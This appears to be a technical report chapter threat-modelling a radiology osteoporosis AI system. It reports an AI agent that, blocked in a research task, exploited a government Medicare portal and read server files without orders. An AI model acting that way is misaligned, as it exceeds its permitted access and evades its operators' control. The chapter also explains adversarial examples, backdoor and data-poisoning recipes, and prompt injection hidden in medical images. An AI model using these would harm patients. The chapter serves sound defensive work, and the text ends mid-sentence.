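A rival practice might want the model to fail, so it might bribe a radiologist, as in ENISA's hypothetical example. A rival software company might instead want to copy the model, which is information disclosure. The osteoporosis model accepts queries only from the practice's own workstation, so an outside company would have to bribe an insider or break in. If a vendor sold the same model to hundreds of hospitals, a rival could perhaps become a customer and send it queries.

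Some people gain from a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that treats osteoporosis profits from false positives, an insurer that pays for the treatment saves money from false negatives, and a patient might want a diagnosis to support a claim. The sums involved are large. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, puts the country's spending on medical, dental and pharmaceutical benefits at over A$52 billion in 2024–25. It also notes that the health department used an AI model from July 2024 to December 2025 to look for possible fraud and incorrect claims by health providers. This is evidence that governments take billing fraud seriously, but not that anyone has manipulated a diagnostic model to commit it.

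A dishonest radiologist in the osteoporosis system would have little reason to manipulate the model, because the radiologist makes the final diagnosis and can write down a false one. Manipulation becomes worthwhile when somebody else relies on the model's score as an independent check, for instance an insurer that pays for treatment only above a certain probability. A practice that agrees to such a rule creates a new motive for attack and should update its threat model.

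Litigation creates a motive to change the record. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.9, the radiologist diagnosed healthy bone, and the patient then broke a hip. The radiologist would benefit if the stored probability were 0.2, or if nobody could prove that the 0.9 had appeared on the screen. Changing the stored probability would be tampering, and denying that the 0.9 was shown would be repudiation. Both threats require access to the patient-file database. ENISA wants the practice to log every action on personal data, including viewing a record, and to be able to attribute each action to a person in a court case.

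### State-backed groups and the false DICOM viewer

A government might want the medical records of particular people, or the ability to disrupt hospitals during a conflict. State-backed groups start with no access but have the skill and patience to obtain almost any kind, so an analyst should assume they can pose threats in all six STRIDE categories. It is often hard to tell whether a state is behind an attack.

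Amri and colleagues at Forescout, a security company, found 29 samples of malware disguised as the Philips DICOM viewer, a program for looking at medical images. People in the United States or Canada had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in December 2024 and January 2025. The fake viewer installed one program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer, another that recorded keystrokes, and a third that mined cryptocurrency. The malware also shut down the computer's security software.

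Amri and colleagues attribute the campaign to Silver Fox, a group based in China. They mention an earlier analysis suggesting that it was a state-style espionage group posing as ordinary criminals. Help Net Security's *China-based Silver Fox spoofs healthcare app to deliver malware* (2025) leaves open whether the Chinese government backs the group. Mining cryptocurrency looks more like crime than espionage, although it could be a disguise.

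The campaign's known threat to hospitals is limited. Forescout has no evidence that anyone hacked Philips or its devices, could not confirm how the fake viewer reached its victims, and names no infected hospital. Amri and colleagues think patients were the likelier targets, because patients often use such viewers to look at their own scans. They worry that a patient could then bring an infected device into a hospital, or connect one from home through a hospital-at-home programme.

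At the radiology practice, the risk would arise when a new patient hands over a memory stick with earlier X-rays on it. Amri and colleagues advise hospitals not to load files from patients' devices onto their workstations. If malware got in, its keystroke recorder could capture the radiologist's password, and an attack that began as spoofing would give an intruder access to the radiologist's account.

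### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, broke into an Australian government website. Unlike the attackers described so far, it had no reason to attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents that the government presented to parliament on 23 November. The agent was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

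OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It needed no account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Under STRIDE, the incident involved elevation of privilege and information disclosure, with a little tampering. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low.

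Services Australia did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and the agency took the portal offline five days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

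In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that AI companies will have to report such incidents immediately. But as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks these incidents, the recommendation is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting. The blog also says that the government has not published the review's findings.

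Lack of motive is a poor reason to rule out an attack in a threat model. The Medicare agent had no grudge and no buyer for the data, only a research task and a barrier in its way. A small radiology practice's database of X-rays and diagnoses could be in the way of another agent's task, even though the practice might reasonably wonder why anyone would attack it.

AI also helps people who do intend harm. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. According to ASD's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so assumptions about risk can become outdated within months. The Medicare case suggests that AI is also lowering the skill needed, since the agent found an exploitable flaw without guidance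 from a human expert. A practice should therefore be wary of dismissing a threat because the attack would require an expert, and should review its assumptions about attackers more than once a year.

### Would an attacker bother with the model?

None of the real incidents above involved an attack on a diagnostic model. This is consistent with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), in which Apruzzese and colleagues from academia and industry argued that real attackers prefer simpler methods. Many evasion attacks in the research literature depend on gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single real attacker who computed gradients.

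*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is similarly sceptical about published "real-world" attacks on models, most of which it takes from a public MITRE catalogue. It discounts some because academics carried them out without malice, and others because success would not have given a real attacker what they wanted.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real attacker cannot see inside a model that detects network intrusions, and that outsiders are not supposed to query it. Outsiders are not supposed to query the osteoporosis system either, but they can see part of its model. The practice retrained only the last layers of a public network, so anyone can download and study the rest.

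ENISA says that evasion is possible here only if the attacker has already compromised a component, such as the scanner or the X-ray software. An attacker who controls the workstation's software could skip the subtle image changes and display a score of 0.1 instead of 0.9. That would usually be easier than evasion, but it would also be easier to expose, because anyone who ran the stored image through the model again would get 0.9. An altered image would give the same false score every time, so an attacker who expects an audit or a court case might think evasion worth the effort.

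The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support Apruzzese and colleagues. The false viewer relied on people running the wrong program, Manage My Health had inadequate controls, and the Medicare portal had a flaw in its public page. But these are only the incidents that somebody noticed. Services Australia missed an intrusion into an ordinary web server for almost three months, and a hospital would probably find a manipulated X-ray harder to notice, since a wrong score looks like an ordinary model error. AI agents could also do the mathematics for attackers who cannot do it themselves, but they would make the simple routes easier too, so attackers might still prefer those.

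Health organisations have suffered ransomware, theft and unauthorised access, while the evidence that attackers could fool, poison or copy a diagnostic model comes from researchers' experiments. With a limited budget, the practice should first deal with passwords, software updates and patients' memory sticks, then look at ML-specific threats from its own staff and suppliers, who already have the access an outsider would need to gain.

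In the table below, "start" marks access an actor already has, and "gain" marks access the actor would have to obtain and could use. A blank means the actor doesn't need that access or is unlikely to get it. The radiologists category includes those who mislabel scans or profit from false diagnoses.

| Actor | None | Network | User account | Training data | Model files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | start | gain | gain | gain | gain |
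| Data thieves | start | gain | gain | gain | |
| Radiologists | | start | start | start | |
| Data scientists | | start | start | start | start |
| Outside labelling firm | | | start | start | |
| Cloud administrators | | start | gain | start | start |
| Publisher of the pre-trained network | | | | | start (before download) |
| Competitors | start | | gain (through a bribed insider) | gain | gain |
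| Patients and insurers with a stake in the diagnosis | start | | gain | | |
| State-backed groups | start | gain | gain | gain | gain |
| AI agents acting without orders | start | gain | gain | gain | gain |

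## How can an attacker mislead the model at the time of diagnosis?

An attacker can make the osteoporosis system produce a wrong score by changing the X-ray, the patient details sent with it or the probability the model returns, without altering the training data or the stored model. The workstation shows the X-ray to the radiologist and sends a copy to the model. An attacker who changes the X-ray before it reaches the workstation can deceive both the radiologist and the model. If only the copy is changed, the radiologist still sees the genuine image and may notice that it doesn't match the false score.

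### Forged and altered images on the network

The DICOM protocol can carry medical images securely, but each hospital has to switch the protection on. Without it, a device identifies itself by a short name from its own settings, which the receiving computer cannot verify. An intruder's laptop could therefore spoof the scanner by using its name, and a device hidden between the scanner and the image store could tamper with each X-ray in transit.

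Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) showed in *CT-GAN* that tampering was possible in a working radiology department, whose hospital had agreed to the test. They took 30 seconds to hide a small computer between a CT scanner and the network, then scanned a dummy. The scanner sent one copy of the images unencrypted to a viewing service and another to the PACS, the hospital's image store. The second copy was sent using TLS, the usual protocol for encrypting network traffic, but its contents were still readable. Within ten minutes the team also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 members of staff.

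The hospital's PACS supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was "not common practice". Some of the systems could not encrypt at all. Mirsky and colleagues say hospitals leave the traffic unencrypted because they keep old scanners and databases that do not support encryption, and because they wrongly assume that a network with no direct internet connection does not need it. In a quick search, they also found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet.

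This was one hospital and one supplier, several years ago, so it is poor evidence of how many hospitals have the problem now. It does show that a team should inspect the traffic itself, because someone who checked only whether the link to the PACS used TLS would have passed it as safe.

ENISA wants the radiology practice to encrypt data from the scanner to the model and the databases. ENISA lists this as a defence against poisoned training data, but encryption also protects data at the time of diagnosis. It does not help against malware on the scanner or the workstation. DICOM files can also carry a digital signature that reveals later changes, although Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a PACS that used one.

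The attacker could also replace the whole X-ray with one from a healthy person. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. This check cannot help with a patient who has no earlier images, and it would not expose a subtle change to the patient's own X-ray.

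### The patient's details

The osteoporosis model also uses the patient's age, sex and BMI. Osteoporosis is more common in older people, in women and in people with a low body weight, and the model has probably learned this from the training data. An attacker who changed an age of 78 to 48 could therefore lower the score without altering the image. The size of the drop would depend on the model's trained weights, but ENISA's system is hypothetical and has none.

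The radiologist types these details in by hand, so an attacker needs only a user account to falsify them. A signature from the scanner would not cover them because they enter the system later. The model server can reject impossible values, such as a BMI of 5, but not plausible false ones, such as an age of 48. A simple precaution is to return the values the model used and display them next to the probability, so that the radiologist can check them against the patient.

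Two other kinds of data need protection even though the model does not use them as medical evidence:

- **Identity.** The model never receives the patient's name, but the workstation needs it to match scores to patients. If someone swaps the identities of two patients, each score is right for the image and wrong for the person.
- **Scale.** A DICOM file can record how much of the body each pixel covers. If the software uses that value to resize the X-ray, a false value would give the model a distorted bone.

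In the hospital network that Mirsky and colleagues describe, an administrative assistant enters each patient's details, and a technician checks the patient's identity against those details before the scan. The assistant's computer is also connected to the internet for email, which makes it a likely way in for an attacker, although it looks unimportant on a diagram of the diagnostic system.

### How an adversarial example works

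Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. The change can be too faint for a person to see, because the attacker spreads it over the whole image and chooses the direction of the change separately for each pixel. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, *y* is the correct answer and *θ* stands for the model's trained weights. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. Its gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, gives the effect on the loss of making each pixel slightly brighter. The sign function gives +1 if brightening the pixel would increase the loss and −1 if darkening it would. The attacker then changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount, *ε*, in that direction.

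For example, a linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of osteoporosis. If osteoporosis is the correct answer, the formula darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, so each change lowers the score.

*Illustration: an invented linear model, with each pixel changed by one grey level out of 255*

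| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 224 × 224 | 50,176 |
| Fall in the score, if the mean absolute weight is 0.01 | 50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 | about 1.97 |
| Original score, for a probability of 0.80 | ln(0.80 / 0.20) | about 1.39 |
| New score | 1.39 − 1.97 | about −0.58 |
| New probability | 1 / (1 + e^0.58) | about 0.36 |

The model now rates a patient it had rated as probably ill as probably healthy, although no pixel has changed by more than one grey level. Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect on the score, because about half of the pixel changes would raise it and the rest would lower it. If every weight had a magnitude of exactly 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by about 0.009, and the probability would stay at 0.80. A model that copes well with a noisy scanner can therefore still fail against a deliberate attack.

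The osteoporosis network is roughly linear for small changes to the image. This approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient at each one. After each step, the attacker resets any pixel value that differs from the original by more than the chosen limit to the nearest value within that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, and Finlayson and colleagues used it on medical images.

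### What the attacker has to know and control

To calculate the gradient exactly, an attacker needs a full copy of the model, including its weights. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In the black-box attacks that Finlayson and colleagues tested, the attacker has no copy and trains a stand-in model instead. The attacker then makes adversarial examples for the stand-in and tries them on the real model. The radiology practice makes this easier by starting from a public network, but the attacker would still need labelled bone X-rays to train the stand-in and would have to allow for the effect of age, sex and BMI.

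The attacker also has to get the altered image to the model. In the osteoporosis system, as ENISA points out, this requires a compromised component, because every image comes from the practice's own scanner. If the practice began to score X-rays that patients bring from elsewhere, an attacker could instead alter the file before it arrived.

Some attacks do not need access to the image file. An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous pattern that pushes the model towards a chosen answer almost wherever it appears in the picture. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor sticking one on a camera lens so that every patient seems to need treatment. The camera would record the patch as part of the image, and a signature or checksum added at capture would confirm the image as genuine. The attacker would still have to tamper with the camera's hardware, but not its software.

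To test how well such attacks work on medical images, Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers from public data. One looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in photographs of skin. They made all three the same way as the osteoporosis model, by retraining a public network on medical images. The noise attacks used 20 steps. The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

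| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch made from a genuine image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

In the last row, a control, covering part of the picture with a piece of ordinary medical image did much less damage, so the attack worked mainly because of its pattern, not because of what it hid. The black-box rows are the most worrying for the radiology practice because the attacker had no copy of the target model. But the stand-in models had the same architecture as their targets, which a real attacker might have to guess.

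The researchers altered the files directly on their own computers, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to get into a hospital's systems. They judged the noise to be invisible without testing this on clinicians. The models were research models from 2018, so the percentages are not estimates for products on sale in 2026. The results are still relevant to the osteoporosis network because the practice would build it in much the same way as those models.

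*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the argument to a wider audience in *Science*. It is a policy article, and the experiment described above comes from the earlier paper. When announcing the *Science* article, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), one research centre involved, acknowledged that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild".

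### Changes that also fool the radiologist

An attacker can change the visible signs of disease by drawing a tumour into a healthy lung or erasing a real one, whereas faint noise changes the score but leaves those signs intact. Mirsky and colleagues automated this tampering for CT scans, which are three-dimensional. Their software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. They trained one network on cancerous nodules to add disease and another on tiny harmless nodules to remove it, using scans from a free public collection.

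Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then each examined the same 80 complete scans without knowing that the study was about tampering. The team had added cancer to 30 of the scans, removed it from 30 and left 20 unaltered. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings where the team had added it, and found none in 81 of the 90 where the team had removed it. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans, so carelessness does not explain their errors on the altered scans.

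The team also tested a screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. It was wrong on all 30 scans with added cancer and on 26 of the 30 with cancer removed. The paper's introduction claims that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was tampered with, but the detailed results do not support that.

Warning the radiologists helped a little. In a second trial, they knew about the attack and looked for fakes among 20 new scans, but most of the tampering still succeeded. The paper reports the success rates inconsistently, giving 60 or 70 per cent for additions and 87 or 90 per cent for removals. Cruder forgeries were easier to catch. When the software pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

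In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on mammograms, which are flat X-ray images like those in the osteoporosis system. They trained a model to detect breast cancer, then used software to make a fake version of each test image, adding cancerous tissue to healthy breasts and removing it from diseased ones. The model classified 363 of the genuine images correctly. It gave the opposite answer for 251 of the fake versions of those images (69 per cent), including 42 of the 44 in which the software had removed a cancer.

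Zhou and colleagues say that these images fooled the model, but this failure differs from the one Finlayson and colleagues produced. If the software has erased the tumour, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the picture. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, the model scored 0.82 at separating real cancers from healthy breasts and 0.94 at separating fake cancers from fake healthy breasts, so it classified the forgeries as the forger intended more reliably than it classified real patients. Making the model more resistant to noise would not help, because it is correctly classifying a false image.

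Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real mammograms from fake ones. They did this in two rounds of about 440 images each, and between the rounds they studied 100 examples of a real image beside its fake version. They did not make diagnoses, so the study does not measure how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

| Years of experience | Fakes spotted, before and after training (%) | Real images recognised, before and after training (%) |
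|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29, then 30 | 94, then 85 |
| 13 | 51, then 65 | 65, then 49 |
| 12 | 35, then 51 | 100, then 97 |
| 7 | 71, then 70 | 94, then 95 |
| Under 1 | 44, then 27 | 61, then 65 |

Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved after the training. The one with 13 years caught more fakes but also rejected many more real images, so they had mostly become more suspicious. A practice could not rely on a short training session like this to protect its patients.

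Neither experiment involved osteoporosis, which weakens the structure of a whole bone instead of adding a lump to it. The results do not show whether osteoporosis would be harder or easier to forge convincingly.

### Instructions hidden in an image

Some newer diagnostic tools use a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in writing. These models are vulnerable to prompt injection, and an attacker can put the instructions in the image itself. The attacker only needs a way to add a few words to an image, and does not need gradients, a stand-in model or knowledge of machine learning.

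In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection on 18 images of confirmed cancers: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked each model to describe the image and added a written instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed this instruction in the request, in the image itself or in an image shown beforehand. The text in images was large and clear, faint or tiny. Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers that the models missed rose steeply.

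| Model | Missed without the attack (%) | Missed with the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Faint and tiny text worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, while faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Clusmann and colleagues also tested an instruction to behave ethically, a second copy of the model to check the first answer, and both together. None of these defences worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack's success rate from 65 to 28 per cent, which is still far too high for a clinic.

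These models date from 2024, and they missed too many cancers to be suitable for diagnosis, even without an attack. All 18 images showed cancer, so the study did not test whether hidden text could make a model report a cancer that was not there.

A later study did test both directions, but on videos of surgery. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave four models 100 short clips and asked them, for example, whether there was bleeding or whether a surgical sponge was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 80 per cent correct, but fell to 45 per cent when the written request contained the false instruction and to 50 per cent when false text stayed on screen for the whole clip. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65 per cent to 21 and 24 per cent respectively.

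In a closer analysis of bleeding detection, false text made the models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that was not there. On clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70 to 3 per cent. Text that imitated the readout of a medical device misled o4-mini-high as often as an obvious caption did, but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also sometimes warned that the text did not fit the video, which is encouraging, but the warnings were too infrequent to serve as a safeguard.

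Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The attacks caused errors in these intermediate answers too. A surgeon who read the explanation to check the verdict could find false observations that supported it. Asking for the reasoning made o4-mini-high more vulnerable to attack and Qwen less vulnerable.

The newer models in this test were more than a year old when the study appeared, and each task had only about ten clips. The study suggests that the weakness persisted in models newer than those of 2024, but it cannot show how a current model would handle an X-ray. The problem also extends beyond images. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found that malicious instructions could manipulate both open and commercial language models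 in prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks.

The osteoporosis network cannot follow instructions written on an X-ray, because it has no language and processes words only as bright or dark pixels. If the practice replaced it with a vision-language model, any outsider who supplied an image could try to mislead the model with written instructions, including a patient with a disc of old scans. X-rays often carry printed text, such as a marker for the left or right side, so a few extra words might not look suspicious. Cropping the image to the bone would remove text from the margins, but not faint text that lies across the bone.

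### Different changes need different defences

A defence that works against one of these attacks may be useless against another. The table shows who each change is likely to fool in the osteoporosis system, or in a version of it with a vision-language model, and which defences address it.

| What the attacker changes | Who is likely to be fooled | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise in the copy sent to the model | The model | Comparing the copy with the image on the workstation; a model trained to resist such noise |
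| A patch on the equipment | The model | A radiologist who looks at the image; inspecting the equipment |
| Hidden text | A vision-language model | Removing text before analysis; a radiologist who reads the image independently |
| Age, sex or BMI | The model, and a radiologist who does not check them | Showing the values used beside the score |
| The probability on its way back | The radiologist | Verifying the server's identity; protecting the reply in transit; scoring the stored image again |
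| The visible signs of disease | The radiologist and the model | Signed images; a repeat scan; comparison with earlier scans |

The radiologist is the natural safeguard against changes that fool only the model. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch a noise attack because the false result contradicts what the image plainly shows. This assumes that the radiologist forms an opinion before trusting the score and that the case is clear. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a clever attacker would pick borderline images, on which specialists already disagree, so even a careful review might not reveal anything odd.

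Some systems have no radiologist to notice that something is wrong. In April 2018, US regulators announced that they had approved the first image-analysis software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. An attacker only has to fool the model in such software, so its makers need stronger technical defences than the radiology practice does.

ENISA recommends adding adversarial examples to the training data and says this does not affect performance. Finlayson and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that several studies found models became more resistant but less accurate. The practice wants to miss as few cases of osteoporosis as possible, so it should measure the loss of accuracy on unaltered X-rays before accepting it.

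To guard against forged disease, the practice has to protect the image from the moment of capture or obtain evidence that the attacker has not touched. For example, it could order a bone density scan on a different machine before starting years of treatment based on one surprising X-ray. Better training cannot solve the problem, and an independent second opinion on the same file would probably repeat the mistake.

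## How can the training data or the model be corrupted before use?

An attacker can tamper with the training data or the stored model by changing labels, adding records, planting a backdoor or swapping the finished model for another. Doing this once can harm any patient the model scores until someone replaces the model, whereas an attacker who alters X-rays at the time of diagnosis has to do it again for every patient.

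### Changed labels and added records

During training, a network compares its output with the label on each image and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. This process does not check whether the label is correct, so a false label affects the weights as much as a true one. Label flipping means changing the labels on images already in the training set.

A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose a group of X-rays look so alike that the network cannot tell them apart, and a share *q* of them have the label "osteoporosis". If the network gives the whole group a probability *p*, its average loss is:

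−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* = *q*, so training pushes the network to report the share of "osteoporosis" labels in the group.

*Illustration: an invented group of 100 similar X-rays, 60 with osteoporosis and 40 without*

| What the attacker does | "Osteoporosis" labels | Records in the group | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Changes 15 "osteoporosis" labels to "normal" | 45 | 100 | 0.45 |
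| Adds 25 diseased X-rays with the label "normal" | 60 | 125 | 0.48 |

In both attacks, the probability falls below one half for the whole group, including patients whose records the attacker did not change. Adding records takes more false labels, but the original labels stay correct, so an audit of the old records would find nothing wrong.

Small classes in the training data are the easiest to corrupt. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attack caused a model that identifies vehicles by sound to classify trucks as cars. The attack poisoned only 0.5 per cent of the training data, but this was about 26 per cent of the truck samples because there were so few of them. The model then misclassified 94.87 per cent of trucks, while its overall accuracy was still 87.44 per cent. The attack also included a trigger pattern, but the model misclassified trucks just as often without it.

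Those data were sounds rather than X-rays, but medical data also contain small groups, such as young men with osteoporosis. ENISA wants the training set to contain equal numbers of "normal" and "osteoporosis" images, which protects the osteoporosis class as a whole but not a small group of patients within it. If there are too few osteoporosis images, ENISA suggests adding altered copies of them. This would also multiply any images of healthy bone that someone had falsely labelled "osteoporosis".

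### A backdoor in a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company is training a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and an attacker wants to be able to make it miss the disease in chosen patients. The attacker picks a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same basic procedure, with a square of 3 × 3 pixels:

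1. The attacker adds the square to some training X-rays that show pneumonia.
2. The attacker changes their labels to "normal".
3. The company trains the model. The unmarked images teach it the signs of pneumonia, and the marked ones teach it to ignore those signs when the square is present.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the square to a patient's X-ray, and the model reports "normal".

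*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks, which use false labels, from "clean-label" attacks, in which the altered images keep their correct labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker might add the square only to X-rays of healthy lungs. A radiologist who checked the labels would find no mistakes, but the model could learn to associate the square with "normal".

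A simplified model shows why the unmarked images do not undo the backdoor. Let its score for an X-ray be:

score = *s*(*x*) + *b* · *m*

Here *s*(*x*) is the evidence of pneumonia in the image, *m* is 1 if the square is present and 0 if not, and *b* is the weight the model gives to the square. Each image contributes (*p* − *y*) · *m* to the gradient for *b*, where *p* is the model's probability and *y* is 1 for "pneumonia" and 0 for "normal". Only marked images affect *b*, because *m* is 0 for the rest, and marked images labelled "normal" always push *b* down. If *b* reaches −6, an attacker who adds the square to an X-ray with a score of 3 (a probability of 0.95) lowers the score to −3 (0.05).

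An ordinary accuracy test uses X-rays without the square, so *b* has no effect and the model performs as well as a clean one. Poisoned images in the test set would not reveal the attack either, because their false labels would match the model's output.

Researchers measure a backdoored model's accuracy on unaltered images. They then add the trigger to images from the other classes and measure the share that the model assigns to the attacker's class, called the attack success rate. A hospital can easily run the first test but not the second, because it does not know the trigger.

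The trigger may also be invisible. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes an earlier attack on skin, kidney and endoscopy images that put the trigger into the image's frequencies, the patterns of fine and coarse detail that make up a picture. A visible trigger might not raise suspicion if it looked like an ordinary side marker. A small metal object next to the patient might also work as a trigger, in which case the attacker would not have to alter a file at the time of diagnosis.

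The osteoporosis network receives only a selected region of the bone, resized to fixed dimensions, so a trigger would have to lie on the bone and be large enough to survive resizing.

### How much poison is needed?

Whether label flipping succeeds depends on the share of false labels among similar cases. If the simplified model above is right, whether a backdoor works depends mainly on the number of marked examples, and adding clean data does little to weaken it. The best evidence for this comes from language models.

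In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

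A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. For the largest model, that was 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This experiment is closer to the radiology practice's situation, because the practice also retrains an existing model.

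In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The simplified model does not predict this, probably because the weights that respond to the trigger in a real network also have other functions. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into a product.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US government agency AHRQ. The attack aimed to make the model give bad medical information to anyone, so it used no trigger. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of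 words) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. The misinformation came from 2,000 false articles, which the researchers generated for five US dollars. The model's results on standard language benchmarks did not change, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports.

The false articles made up only 0.001 per cent of the training data, but they were a much larger share of the training data on vaccines, which are a small part of a general training set. The attack is therefore less surprising than the figure suggests. *Poisoned Acoustics* shows the same effect with trucks.

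For image classifiers, the lowest number of poisoned examples shown to be enough for a backdoor is one, and that result is theoretical. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives conditions under which it holds for linear models and for a common type of neural network. The attacker designs the example and the trigger together, and the paper's definition does not require the example to look like a real image, so a radiologist might notice it at once.

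Experiments on medical images usually report the poisoned share of the training data as a percentage. *BAPLe++* (2026) poisons 5 per cent of the training data in six collections, three of them chest X-rays, using a trigger that combines faint noise with a patch of 24 × 24 pixels in the bottom-left corner. It adapts large medical models with only 32 images per class, so in a collection with two classes the attacker would control about three of 64 images. It is hard to infer from such percentages how many poisoned images an attacker would need in a much larger training set.

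*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a synthesis of other studies, claims that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a convolutional network, whether the network trains on 10,000 images or a million. The paper argues that training repeats the data, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes, however many clean images there are. This is a reasonable argument that clean data do not dilute a backdoor much, but it does not explain why the threshold should be 200 rather than 20 or 2,000.

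The results for language models do not carry over directly to the osteoporosis network, for several reasons:

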